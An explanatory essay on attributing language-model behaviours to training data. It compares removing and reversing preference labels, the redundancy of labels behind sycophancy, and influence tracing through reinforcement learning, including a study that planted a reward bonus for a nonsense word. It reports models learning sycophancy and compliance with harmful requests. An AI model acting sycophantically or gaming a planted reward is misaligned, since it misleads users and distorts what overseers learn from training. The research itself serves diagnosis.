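Reversing a label removes its pull on the reward model and adds a pull in the opposite direction. If the trained model gives the recorded choice a probability $p$, the original pull is proportional to $1 - p$ and the new one is proportional to $p$, so reversing the label has about $1/(1-p)$ times the effect of removing it. For a label that the model predicts with 95% probability, reversal has about 20 times the effect of removal.

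Suppose a reward model was built on a language model that already undervalued refusals, so that training on 1,000 votes against refusals barely changed it. Removing those votes would leave the failure in place. Reversing them might fix it, because the model would then be trained on 1,000 examples that contradict its existing bias. The Arena result is equally consistent with this explanation and with one in which the votes created the failure. To find out which is correct, a developer would have to train the reward model without those votes.

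Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares both interventions on a policy trained with DPO, the open model OLMo 2. During preference training, the model had started to comply with certain harmful requests that it previously refused. The researchers represented this change as a direction in the model's internal activity, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple methods of this kind are first-order approximations to a generalised influence function.

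Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their labels reversed reduced it by 78%. The removal result is evidence that, given the rest of the data, much of the behaviour would not have occurred without these pairs. The 78% figure overstates the effect of the original labels because it also includes the effect of 30,000 reversed labels that were never in the original dataset.

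Labels can cause a behavior even if removing many of them does not reduce it. Blank and colleagues, who had shown that reversing labels could almost eliminate sycophancy in OLMo 3, tried Goodfire's method on the same problem. Removing up to 60,000 flagged pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. They also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without changing the sycophancy. When labels are this redundant, leave-one-out retraining gives each one an effect near zero, even though together they caused the failure.

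Other habits can be just as hard to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied a version of OLMo 3 trained to imitate written answers, without preference labels. They removed the 10% of examples that various methods, including influence functions, identified as causes of a habit, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. This worked better than removing examples at random for refusal, but not for most other habits. Most of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone, and the researchers suspect that the model had acquired them before this stage of training.

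### Following a label to the policy

In a pipeline with a separate reward model, a label affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. If the policy reached the ideal solution, removing one of the 60 votes for $A$ would lower the odds of it writing $A$ rather than $B$ by 1.7% with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 1, and by 15% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Real training only approaches this solution, over many rounds. A changed score alters the policy, which then writes different responses to be scored in the next round.

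*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends leave-one-out effects across such rounds. To estimate how the final policy would differ if one sample had been missing from one training update, it carries the small initial change forward through every later update. The full formula also includes the change in what the policy generates next.

A method for estimating each sample's influence, including its effect through later updates, was tested on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples and retraining for two rounds. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, although a simpler method that ignores later updates did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Including the change in what the policy generates made almost no difference. In a simulated moon landing, some samples looked harmful over a short period but helped in the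 long run, so a developer who measured influence only within one round would have discarded them.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a language model. Filtering out harmful samples reduced the model's toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training. The samples were the policy's own responses, and an automatic toxicity classifier scored them to supply the reward. The method therefore traces how scored responses affect the final policy, but not how a rater's label affects the score.

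Even on that later path, attribution can look more successful than it is. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a known cause by giving a small language model a bonus during training whenever certain responses contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the responses that had earned the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common in each of three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

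Gradient-based methods, including relatives of the influence function, mostly identified the training steps in which the model learned something, not the responses that taught it the nonsense word. They seemed to find the responsible responses more than four times as often as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone did about as well, and in two of the three runs it matched or beat the best of these methods. Attempts to pick out individual responses gave different results between runs, and even between two batches of responses from the same trained model.

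None of these studies traces the effect of a human rater's label through a reward model to a policy trained against it. To do so with current methods, a developer would have to retrain both models several times without the label. The effect of a single label would probably be too small to distinguish from the differences between runs, so the test is practical only for large groups of labels.
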